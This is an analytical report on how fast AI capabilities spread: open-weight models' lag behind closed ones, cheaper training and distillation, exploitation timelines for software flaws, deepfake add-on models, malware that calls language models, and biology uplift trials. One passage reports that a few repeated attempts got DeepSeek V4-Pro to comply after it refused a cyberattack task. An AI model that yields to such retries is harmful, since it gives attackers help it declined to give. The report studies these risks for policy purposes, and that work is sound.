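Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the stricter count works. Released on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, which was above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release. The lag grows every day until a better open model comes out, so it would have passed six months if none had done so by 28 May.

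The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A lag of four months is therefore a favourable reading of the data. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a difference of 7 points.

AISI measured the lag only for cyberattacks. It first gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI then had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model of similar age that was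 never among the leaders.

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on these tests had narrowed. The test networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. The closed models used for comparison were all older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose results in April 2026 were among the largest jumps AISI had seen. Open models had caught up with where closed models stood in February, which does not show that they would match those jumps equally fast.

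Lyptus Research measured models by how long a person would need to do the hacking tasks that the models can complete. The Decoder reports that Lyptus found open models about 5.7 months behind the leading models. The length of task that the leading models could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

More recent estimates also disagree. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used a cyber version of Epoch's index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka compared general scores on 3 December and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Because these sources used different tests and rules, the difference between AISI's figure and Barry's does not show that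 the cyber gap has widened again.

How far even a single model trails the leading ones depends on the test. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, on a benchmark of financial research. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November on a much broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the leading closed model scored 65.

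### Why the lag in real use may be different

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is. Epoch AI warns that its figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones may be too low for this reason. It cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. PYMNTS reports that Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its index so that laboratories cannot train on most of it.

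Epoch's figure also leaves out models that lack enough public test results, and closed developers sometimes keep their strongest models private. If a company used a model internally for four months before selling access to it, and an equally capable open model appeared four months after sales began, the actual lag would be eight months, but outsiders could measure only four.

A model may also match an older one on tests without being reliable enough for anybody to use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. "Nobody" is surely too strong. The difference between test performance and practical usefulness also matters for misuse, because a model that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack may be of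 little use to a novice.

The analyst firm RedMonk tried to estimate when open models became "good enough". According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about its findings, RedMonk used the closed models of November 2025 as an example of that level and thought open models had reached it by April 2026, or by July at the latest. That is a lag of five to eight months, though a different threshold could give a different lag.

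A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the leading models are. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's figure of a four-month lag, because four months is enough for a large gap to develop when closed models improve quickly.

Kimi K3 can be downloaded, but it is too large to run on a personal computer, so most people would have to rent processors or pay a company that hosts it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year. A criminal gang that can rent a server may therefore gain a capability several months before a hobbyist who has only a home computer.

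Other differences make dangerous use possible sooner. An attacker may get more from an open model that complies than from a stronger closed model that refuses. AISI reports that safeguards barely impeded its tests of open models, and that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, a few repeated attempts were enough to get it to comply. Closed models can also refuse defenders. According to @IT, Hugging Face staff responding to a cyberattack asked closed models for help, but built-in safeguards blocked the requests, so they used an open GLM model instead.

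Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $1,000, an attacker could attempt 80 such tasks with Claude or about 3,570 with DeepSeek. So even if a capability reaches open models five months late, people may be able to use it far more often there.

### Cheaper training

Even if nobody released any weights, more developers could build a given capability each year, because training gets cheaper. Processors do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations. For example, training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

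They describe two consequences of the same improvement in efficiency. In the "access effect", the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. In the "performance effect", a fixed budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level will fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly a factor of four each year. The following example uses that rate, with all other figures invented. A dangerous capability costs $100 million to train in year 0. Five large laboratories have $100 million each, 100 smaller companies have $5 million each, and 10,000 research groups have $200,000 each.

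| Year | Cost of the dangerous capability | Developers who can afford it | What $100 million buys, at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 5 | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million | 5 | $400 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | 5 | $1.6 billion |
| 3 | $1.6 million | 105 | $6.4 billion |
| 4 | $390,000 | 105 | $26 billion |
| 5 | $98,000 | 10,105 | $102 billion |

The number of possible holders appears to stay the same for two years, then jumps to 105 and later to more than 10,000, although nobody has leaked or published anything new about the capability itself. Meanwhile, the five large laboratories have moved far ahead, and they still outspend each smaller company by 20 to 1 and each research group by 500 to 1.

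Whether that lead protects anyone depends on the balance between attack and defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large laboratories could use their better models, or many more copies of them, to detect attacks by people with weaker ones. This could work for software flaws but may not for a poison or a pathogen, because even a very capable protein-prediction model may fail to find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design. Defenders would then have only the adaptation period, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, and would need to use it for measures other than better AI.

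A leading developer's advantage can also shrink when performance on a task nears its limit, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. By the early 2000s, for example, programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy, and a bigger budget could not improve them much further. Smaller developers keep approaching the ceiling while the leaders can barely improve, so the gap between them closes.

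Their basic model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, but the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their improvements secret, which slows the spread. The model also assumes that developers can use only AI systems they train themselves. If one of the five laboratories in the table released its weights in year 0, the other 10,100 developers would get the capability early, the smaller companies by three years and the rest by five.

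They would still have to pay to use it, but that is much cheaper than training. Cottier estimated in 2022 that running one copy of BLOOM, an open model similar to GPT-3, cost about $240 a day and produced 150 million words. He thought hundreds to thousands of people could run such a model independently, at a time when only well-funded companies and their partners had built one.

### Distillation

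In March 2023, shortly after the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford University demonstrated how little distillation can cost. They trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model, and reported spending less than $600. They judged the resulting model, Alpaca, similar to OpenAI's model at following simple instructions. The test was narrow, and Alpaca got most of its knowledge from LLaMA. But the result showed that people can copy some of what a model has learned without access to its weights, if they can buy its answers.

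In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models, according to @IT. The White House hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Opponents of restrictions on open models responded with a public letter, which 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed by that weekend.

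Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe distillation explains much of the Chinese laboratories' progress, and that several of the leading laboratories deny it. The timing of a release cannot show who is right, because a laboratory that copied a model's answers and one that independently followed the same published research could both release a model a few months after the original.

Better defences against distillation could test how much Chinese models have depended on it. In October Anthropic described stronger measures against distillation, and American developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. If distillation was important, Chinese models should now fall further behind. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But the United States also tightened its rules on renting advanced processors to Chinese companies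 at about the same time, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has too few processors. A longer lag could therefore result from either the stronger defences or the shortage of processors.

American developers usually object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service. @IT explains that they avoid relying on copyright because lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model's weights. A developer can use its terms of service to justify closing a customer's account, but they probably offer no way to recover a distilled model from the thousands of people who later download it.

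### What happens to released weights

Once a model's weights are openly released, people soon build other models from them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined nearly two million models on Hugging Face. Many of the models' pages name the model they were built from, so the researchers could construct family trees and compare each model with its parent.

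"Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem: 2 Million Models on Hugging Face" found that licences tended to become more permissive from one generation of models to the next, often in violation of the original terms. Model descriptions became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Restrictions and warnings can therefore disappear even if nobody sets out to remove them. As a hypothetical example, if each new version has an 80 percent chance of keeping a ban on military use, only about 33 percent of models will still have it after five generations.

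The number of derivatives is a poor guide to how many people use a model, because many derivatives may have hardly any users and private copies aren't counted. Usage figures are a slightly better guide. @IT reports that Chinese models handled 63 percent of the text that business customers processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, in the first week of July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in early 2025. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so companies that choose it are probably quicker than most to adopt new ones. The figure also includes models that run on somebody else's servers, where the host can still refuse a customer.

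RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown overall, and that developers increasingly delay for commercial reasons rather than for safety reviews. Some developers have also tightened their licences. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max but offers a permissive licence for a version about a ninetieth of the size, which far more people can run.

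## Measurements of misuse after knowledge or models become public

Download counts measure how widely people have copied a capability, but they provide little evidence of how people have used it. Two fields have evidence closer to harm. Security companies record attacks on software flaws before and after the flaws become public, and researchers have counted the image models that people have adapted to depict real individuals.

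### Attacks before and after disclosure

The antivirus company Symantec kept records of the program files that consenting customers downloaded, whether or not the files looked harmful. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched these records from 11 million computers for attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. For each publicly known software flaw, they listed the malicious files that Symantec had since linked to it and found the earliest download of any of those files. If that download came before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had been using the flaw before the public knew about it.

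Bilge and Dumitras found 18 software flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such early attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the flaws, they had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The number of different malicious files using the flaws rose at least 183-fold, which Bilge and Dumitras attributed mainly to attackers reusing methods that had already worked.

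These factors are imprecise. The researchers measured attacks before disclosure by counting downloads of the malicious files, and attacks after disclosure by counting detections by antivirus software, which usually recognises an attack only once somebody has described it. For four of the flaws, attacks had reached only one computer each before disclosure, so even a hundredfold increase would be a small number of attacks.

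Disclosure often comes with a patch, and attackers can also learn from the patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. When a maker patched a previously secret flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Some of the rise in attacks after disclosure may therefore come from the patch and not the announcement.

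The 2006 study also found that attacks on secret flaws fell rapidly once somebody published them, which seems to contradict the later result. The choice of flaws may explain part of the difference. Bilge and Dumitras could include a flaw only if Symantec had linked it to known malicious files, so they would have missed flaws that attackers ignored or soon abandoned.

The way a flaw is disclosed also affects how attacks spread. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed fully to the public with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more potential targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. Earlier attacks can still do more damage because fewer people have installed a patch by then. The effect was larger when many other flaws were becoming public, perhaps because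 attackers choose times when security staff are busy.

Publicity can also help defenders by putting pressure on software makers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) concluded in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that makers release patches sooner once a flaw is public. A simple plot of the same data on the blog Shape of Code (2016) did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs, but such a plot can mislead because people may report the most serious flaws privately and makers may fix those first. The data are also over twenty years old (from 2001 to 2003, according to the blog), and makers now release many patches automatically.

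### From the first attack to the installed patch

A computer is in danger from the day attackers can exploit a flaw until the day its owner installs a patch. Disclosing the flaw can change both dates. The following table gives invented figures for one hospital, in days from disclosure.

| What happens | Attacks begin | Patch available | Hospital installs patch | Days in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
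| Attackers find the flaw long before anyone else | −60 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| The maker announces the flaw with a patch | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| The same, but AI helps attackers start sooner | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| The same as the second row, but the hospital is quicker | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Somebody announces the flaw before a patch exists | 5 | 20 | 30 | 25 |

In the first row, an earlier announcement with a patch could have spared the hospital most of the 70 days. In the last row, the announcement came too early and exposed the hospital for 25 days. A hospital that installs patches within three days avoids the attacks in the second row. Even if AI let attackers start on day 1, that hospital would be in danger for only two days.

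Some of these days are more dangerous than others. Suppose that in the first row one gang makes one attack a day across the whole country while the flaw is secret, and many gangs together make 1,000 a day once it is public. There are then 60 attacks in the 60 secret days and 10,000 in the ten public days. Installing the fix promptly would prevent far more attacks than discovering the flaw earlier, although a careful spy may do more damage with one of the first 60 attacks than a common criminal does with a hundred of the later ones.

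### Whether attackers are getting faster

Google's security researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives their figures as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means attacks began, on average, before a patch was available.

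Another data set, the Zero Day Clock, measures the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first reliable evidence of an exploit. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the median fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026. Both series cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so they do not show that attackers exploit a typical flaw immediately.

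The median has also fallen partly because attackers have had less time to exploit recent flaws. Suppose attackers exploit 40 percent of each year's flaws on the day of disclosure and the other 60 percent three years later. In mid-2026, the median would be three years for flaws disclosed in 2018 but zero for those disclosed in 2025, because the slower attacks would not have happened yet. The median would fall even though attackers had not become any faster. Attackers may really be getting faster, but nobody can judge by how much without allowing for the attacks still to come.

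Dates of exploitation and patching are often unreliable or missing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined public records of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For nearly two thirds of them, the earliest exploitation date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the first attack. They could date a patch for only 15.7 percent. An error in their data collection also counted the publication of attack code as an attack, which affected 40 percent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement.

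After the least reliable dates were excluded, the recorded patch and recorded exploitation could be put in order for 366 flaws. The patch came first for 307 of them. For the other 59, the evidence of a patch came a median of 7.6 days after the evidence of exploitation. This looks much better for defenders than Google's average, but late catalogue listings can make an attack seem to follow a patch when it came before.

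It is also unclear how much AI has contributed to faster exploitation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in 2025 that the time from disclosure to exploitation had shrunk to days and that AI would "almost certainly" reduce it further. Its New Zealand counterpart advises organisations that AI already leaves them less time to patch. These agencies may have evidence they cannot publish, but the published figures do not separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as criminals specialising and sharing access. Google's average time to exploitation had fallen below zero by 2024, long before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

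*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Kutscher reports that attackers had begun to use AI, but he does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Exploits were the most common way in, but they started only 32 percent of the intrusions, so even perfect patching would not have prevented most of the others.

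### Early evidence from Mythos Preview

The launch of Mythos Preview allowed a more direct test of how AI affects the balance between attackers and defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large American firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed in their products and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

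As disclosures increased, the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because more flaws were disclosed. The extra disclosures therefore did not lead to more exploited flaws or make attacks rarer.

The share of flaws that attackers were already using when the firm disclosed them fell by about 70 percent. Mosk thinks the model may have helped defenders find flaws before attackers did. That would fit the defensive half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's offensive-then-defensive scaling, but they assume that both sides improve, and here the defenders had a better tool than the attackers.

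The release also changed where independent researchers, who did not have the model, looked for flaws. Many of them earn money by reporting flaws to the companies responsible. A researcher who had previously worked only on the favoured firms' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. The release may thus have brought firms without access some help from human researchers.

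Mosk's results cover only a few months, and Anthropic did not choose the firms at random. Chinese firms also operate under different disclosure rules, although a comparison with large firms elsewhere gave broadly similar results for exploitation. The data record when a maker released a fix, but not when a hospital installed it. If customers cannot keep up with twice as many patches, they will miss some of the protection. Britain's NCSC predicts such a "patch wave" (Paganini, 2026, *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*). This would also create the kind of busy period in which full disclosure has helped attackers most.

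### Deepfake models anyone can download

Image models are a useful test of what happens when a capability spreads and defences are weak, because a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image has no remedy comparable to a software maker's patch.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied models that people had adapted to produce deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable individuals. On Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, creators could add a "Celebrity" tag to models that depict real people. The study used the site's data to collect all 34,439 models with this tag, which were downloaded about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

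They then examined 15,349 adapted versions of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. This time they read the models' names and descriptions instead of relying on the tag. About 2,000 were for making deepfakes, and 96 percent of those depicted women. Many of the subjects were film actors or musicians, but one "Celebrity" model on Civitai depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

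Most of these models are small add-on files made by a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A general image model contains large tables of weights, and retraining one with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns would mean adjusting 9 million numbers. LoRA leaves the table unchanged and trains two smaller tables, for example one of 3,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 3,000, whose product the model adds to the original. Together they contain 96,000 numbers, about 1 percent as many, so training needs much less memory and the resulting file is easy to share.

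Hawkins and colleagues found creators who had used as few as 20 pictures of a person for training. One online tutorial advertised that training took 15 minutes on a home computer with a powerful graphics card. Someone who downloads the finished file only has to load it alongside the general model and describe the picture they want.

A few people supplied a large share of these files. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the accounts uploaded only one. The models averaged more than 400 downloads each. Estimates that count only the people skilled enough to adapt a model would therefore miss most of the people who can use the adapted model.

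Uploads grew quickly, to almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. They jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44 percent of new Flux add-ons on Civitai were for deepfakes. The timing suggests that a better general model led to more misuse, though easier training methods and a growing audience could also have contributed.

### From downloads to harm

Download counts do not measure harm, because one person may download fifty models and never use them, while another may make thousands of images with one. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not test what the models produced. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had explicit tags, but Civitai's rules against sexual depictions of real people gave creators a reason to hide what a model was for. The study also missed models that people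 kept to themselves or shared privately.

Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 percent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The share of students who were victims may be lower, because many students can hear about the same image, but the survey indicates that the problem reaches well beyond film stars.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. A 260-fold increase is hard to explain by more searching alone. But video models also improved greatly over the same period, and the totals do not show how many of the videos were made with open-weight models.

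Closed services can cause the same kind of harm if their safeguards are weak. Grok, for example, is a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers. Apple threatened to remove it from the App Store over sexualised deepfakes, according to a news report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images.

Even so, the evidence that wide release increased harm is stronger for these images than for software flaws, which matches Kapoor and colleagues' earlier judgements of the two. The size of the increase is uncertain because nobody knows how many images people would have made with closed services or Photoshop instead.

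### Misuse of open-weight language models

Language models leave less evidence than image models, since a scam email does not reveal which model wrote it. Some malicious programs do reveal which model they use, because they contact it while they run. Kutscher mentions two, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. Google's researchers found that PROMPTSTEAL used a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. It reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have blocked its requests.

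Another program Kutscher describes, QUIETVAULT, steals passwords and similar credentials. It checks whether the victim's computer already has AI tools installed and uses any it finds to search for valuable files. The attacker does not need to supply a model, so restricting who can download one would not prevent this attack.

Reports of misuse are also a poor way to compare open and closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its closed model, Claude, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had then demanded money. The company could describe the crime in detail because the criminal had worked through its service. If the same person had used an open-weight model at home, investigators might have found the stolen data without learning that AI was involved. A shortage of similar reports about open-weight models would therefore be weak evidence that they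 are safer.

None of these cases caused mass casualties, and counts of common crimes are weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is. Suppose people use an open-weight model in risky ways 15 million times without causing a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe per use could still be as high as one in 5 million, because 15 million uses would then have a 5 percent chance of causing none. At that rate, the next 15 million uses would have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one.

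## Experiments and forecasts on what recipients can do

Records of past misuse are a poor guide to what people could do with knowledge they have just received. Researchers can test this more directly by giving volunteers a tool or information, setting them a task and measuring how far they get. They call the improvement over what people can do without that help "uplift".

### A bomb design from public sources

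In May 1964 the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out how easily another country could design an atomic bomb. It hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, and asked them to design a bomb using only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. The bomb had to be powerful enough that a small country could change its standing in the world by building a few. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because the "Nth country" could be any future nuclear power.

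The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's weapons experts apparently considered the result a credible design for an implosion bomb, though only a heavily redacted version of Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) is public.

This suggests that secrecy about bomb design would delay capable people by a few years at most. But the physicists did not have to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, make the parts or test the bomb, and those steps would cost a small country far more than the calculations. The experiment measured the physicists' ability, but without a second team working from secret documents, it could not measure uplift, meaning how much time a leak of those documents would have saved.

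### Novices in a biology laboratory

A much larger experiment with AI did include a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have the leading language models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial reasonably approximates the use of an open-weight model without safeguards.

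Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions or teacher. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

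The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, chance could hide a sizeable effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

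The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

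Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. The model estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86 percent. The 1.4 estimate is a prediction for a hypothetical new task, so cubing it to get 2.7 does not give the effect on three tasks in a row. For the three core tasks together, the same model estimated that AI multiplies success by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

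There were other signs that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group took about six fewer days. The difference in success just missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. With several tasks tested, one may also reach significance by chance.

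The researchers made the trial easier than a real attack in some ways, by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But it was also harder in that participants could not study at home, ask an expert or continue after eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos convey some of the tacit knowledge that text leaves out. Two fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

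The models are also old. Participants started with OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and GPT-5 became available only in the second half of the trial. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, anybody could probably download models of similar general ability by early 2026. The trial may therefore be better evidence about the open models of that period than about the closed models of late 2026.

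### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A reanalysis suggests that newer models might have helped more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examines the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. Before doing any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method. According to the original paper, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so lack of practical skill appeared to be the main obstacle.

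But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and in their final attempts 27 people used the wrong ones and four others used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been 41 percent instead of 21 percent. If the other 31 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

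Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The older models also did much worse with badly written questions. This is evidence that the models' advice has improved, but people may still fail to carry it out. As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used 2026 models.

### Novices at a computer

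Tests without laboratory work have found larger effects, even with models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87).

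Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and not using it. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer coding problems, usually one each. Ten people are too few to represent novices in general, and some participants already had experience testing language models.

On four of the tests, Zhang and colleagues could compare novices with experts who had only the internet, and novices with AI did better on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have been less than the novices had. On one test of solving problems in virology experiments, experts averaged 22 percent and novices with AI averaged 28 percent, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent without human help, so some novices would evidently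 have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. This is probably part of the explanation, since a model can fully answer a written question but cannot do the physical work of an experiment. It does not explain why so many novices in the laboratory trial chose the wrong DNA, because that was also a digital task. Those novices had to work out what to ask the model and what information to give it, whereas a test question supplies both. They also often could not tell when the model's answer was wrong.

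Other trials ask people to write a plan for an attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reviewed seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, and that this finding contributed to the company's decision to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly.

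Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a written-plan trial with 20 people for Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, and the median score was zero with both models. This suggests that Beam adds little for a typical novice. But the median doesn't show how the best performers did, and they matter most here. If four people in a group of ten wrote excellent plans and the other six scored zero, the median would still be zero.

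| Task | Participants | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work over eight weeks | 153 novices | AI and internet, or internet alone | 5.2 percent succeeded with AI, 6.6 percent without | Hong and colleagues |
| Problems on a computer | 57 novices, 47 of them with technical backgrounds | AI, or internet alone | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Zhang and colleagues |
| Written plan | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude and internet, or internet alone | Notable uplift | Future of Life Institute and Zhang and colleagues |
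| Written plan | 20 people | Beam, or Kimi K3 | Median of zero with both | Reflection AI |

None of these trials measured help for people who already know the subject. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with trained biologists, who scored significantly higher on written tasks with the model than with the internet alone, though none produced a fully workable plan. The company later judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources, and acknowledged that its assessment of biological risk was less clear-cut than for earlier models. A skilled group can recognise bad advice and already has people to do the practical work, so the novice trials may understate what such a group would gain.

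### Tests before the weights are public

A large trial takes longer than most companies are willing to wait. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published lessons from one of the Active Site trial's authors. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running. The author proposed running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests companies run before each release.

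The proposal relies on companies being able to tighten a model's protections if a later trial finds a problem. The maker of an open-weight model cannot do that, so it has to estimate before release what other people might turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated a highly skilled attacker by training the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

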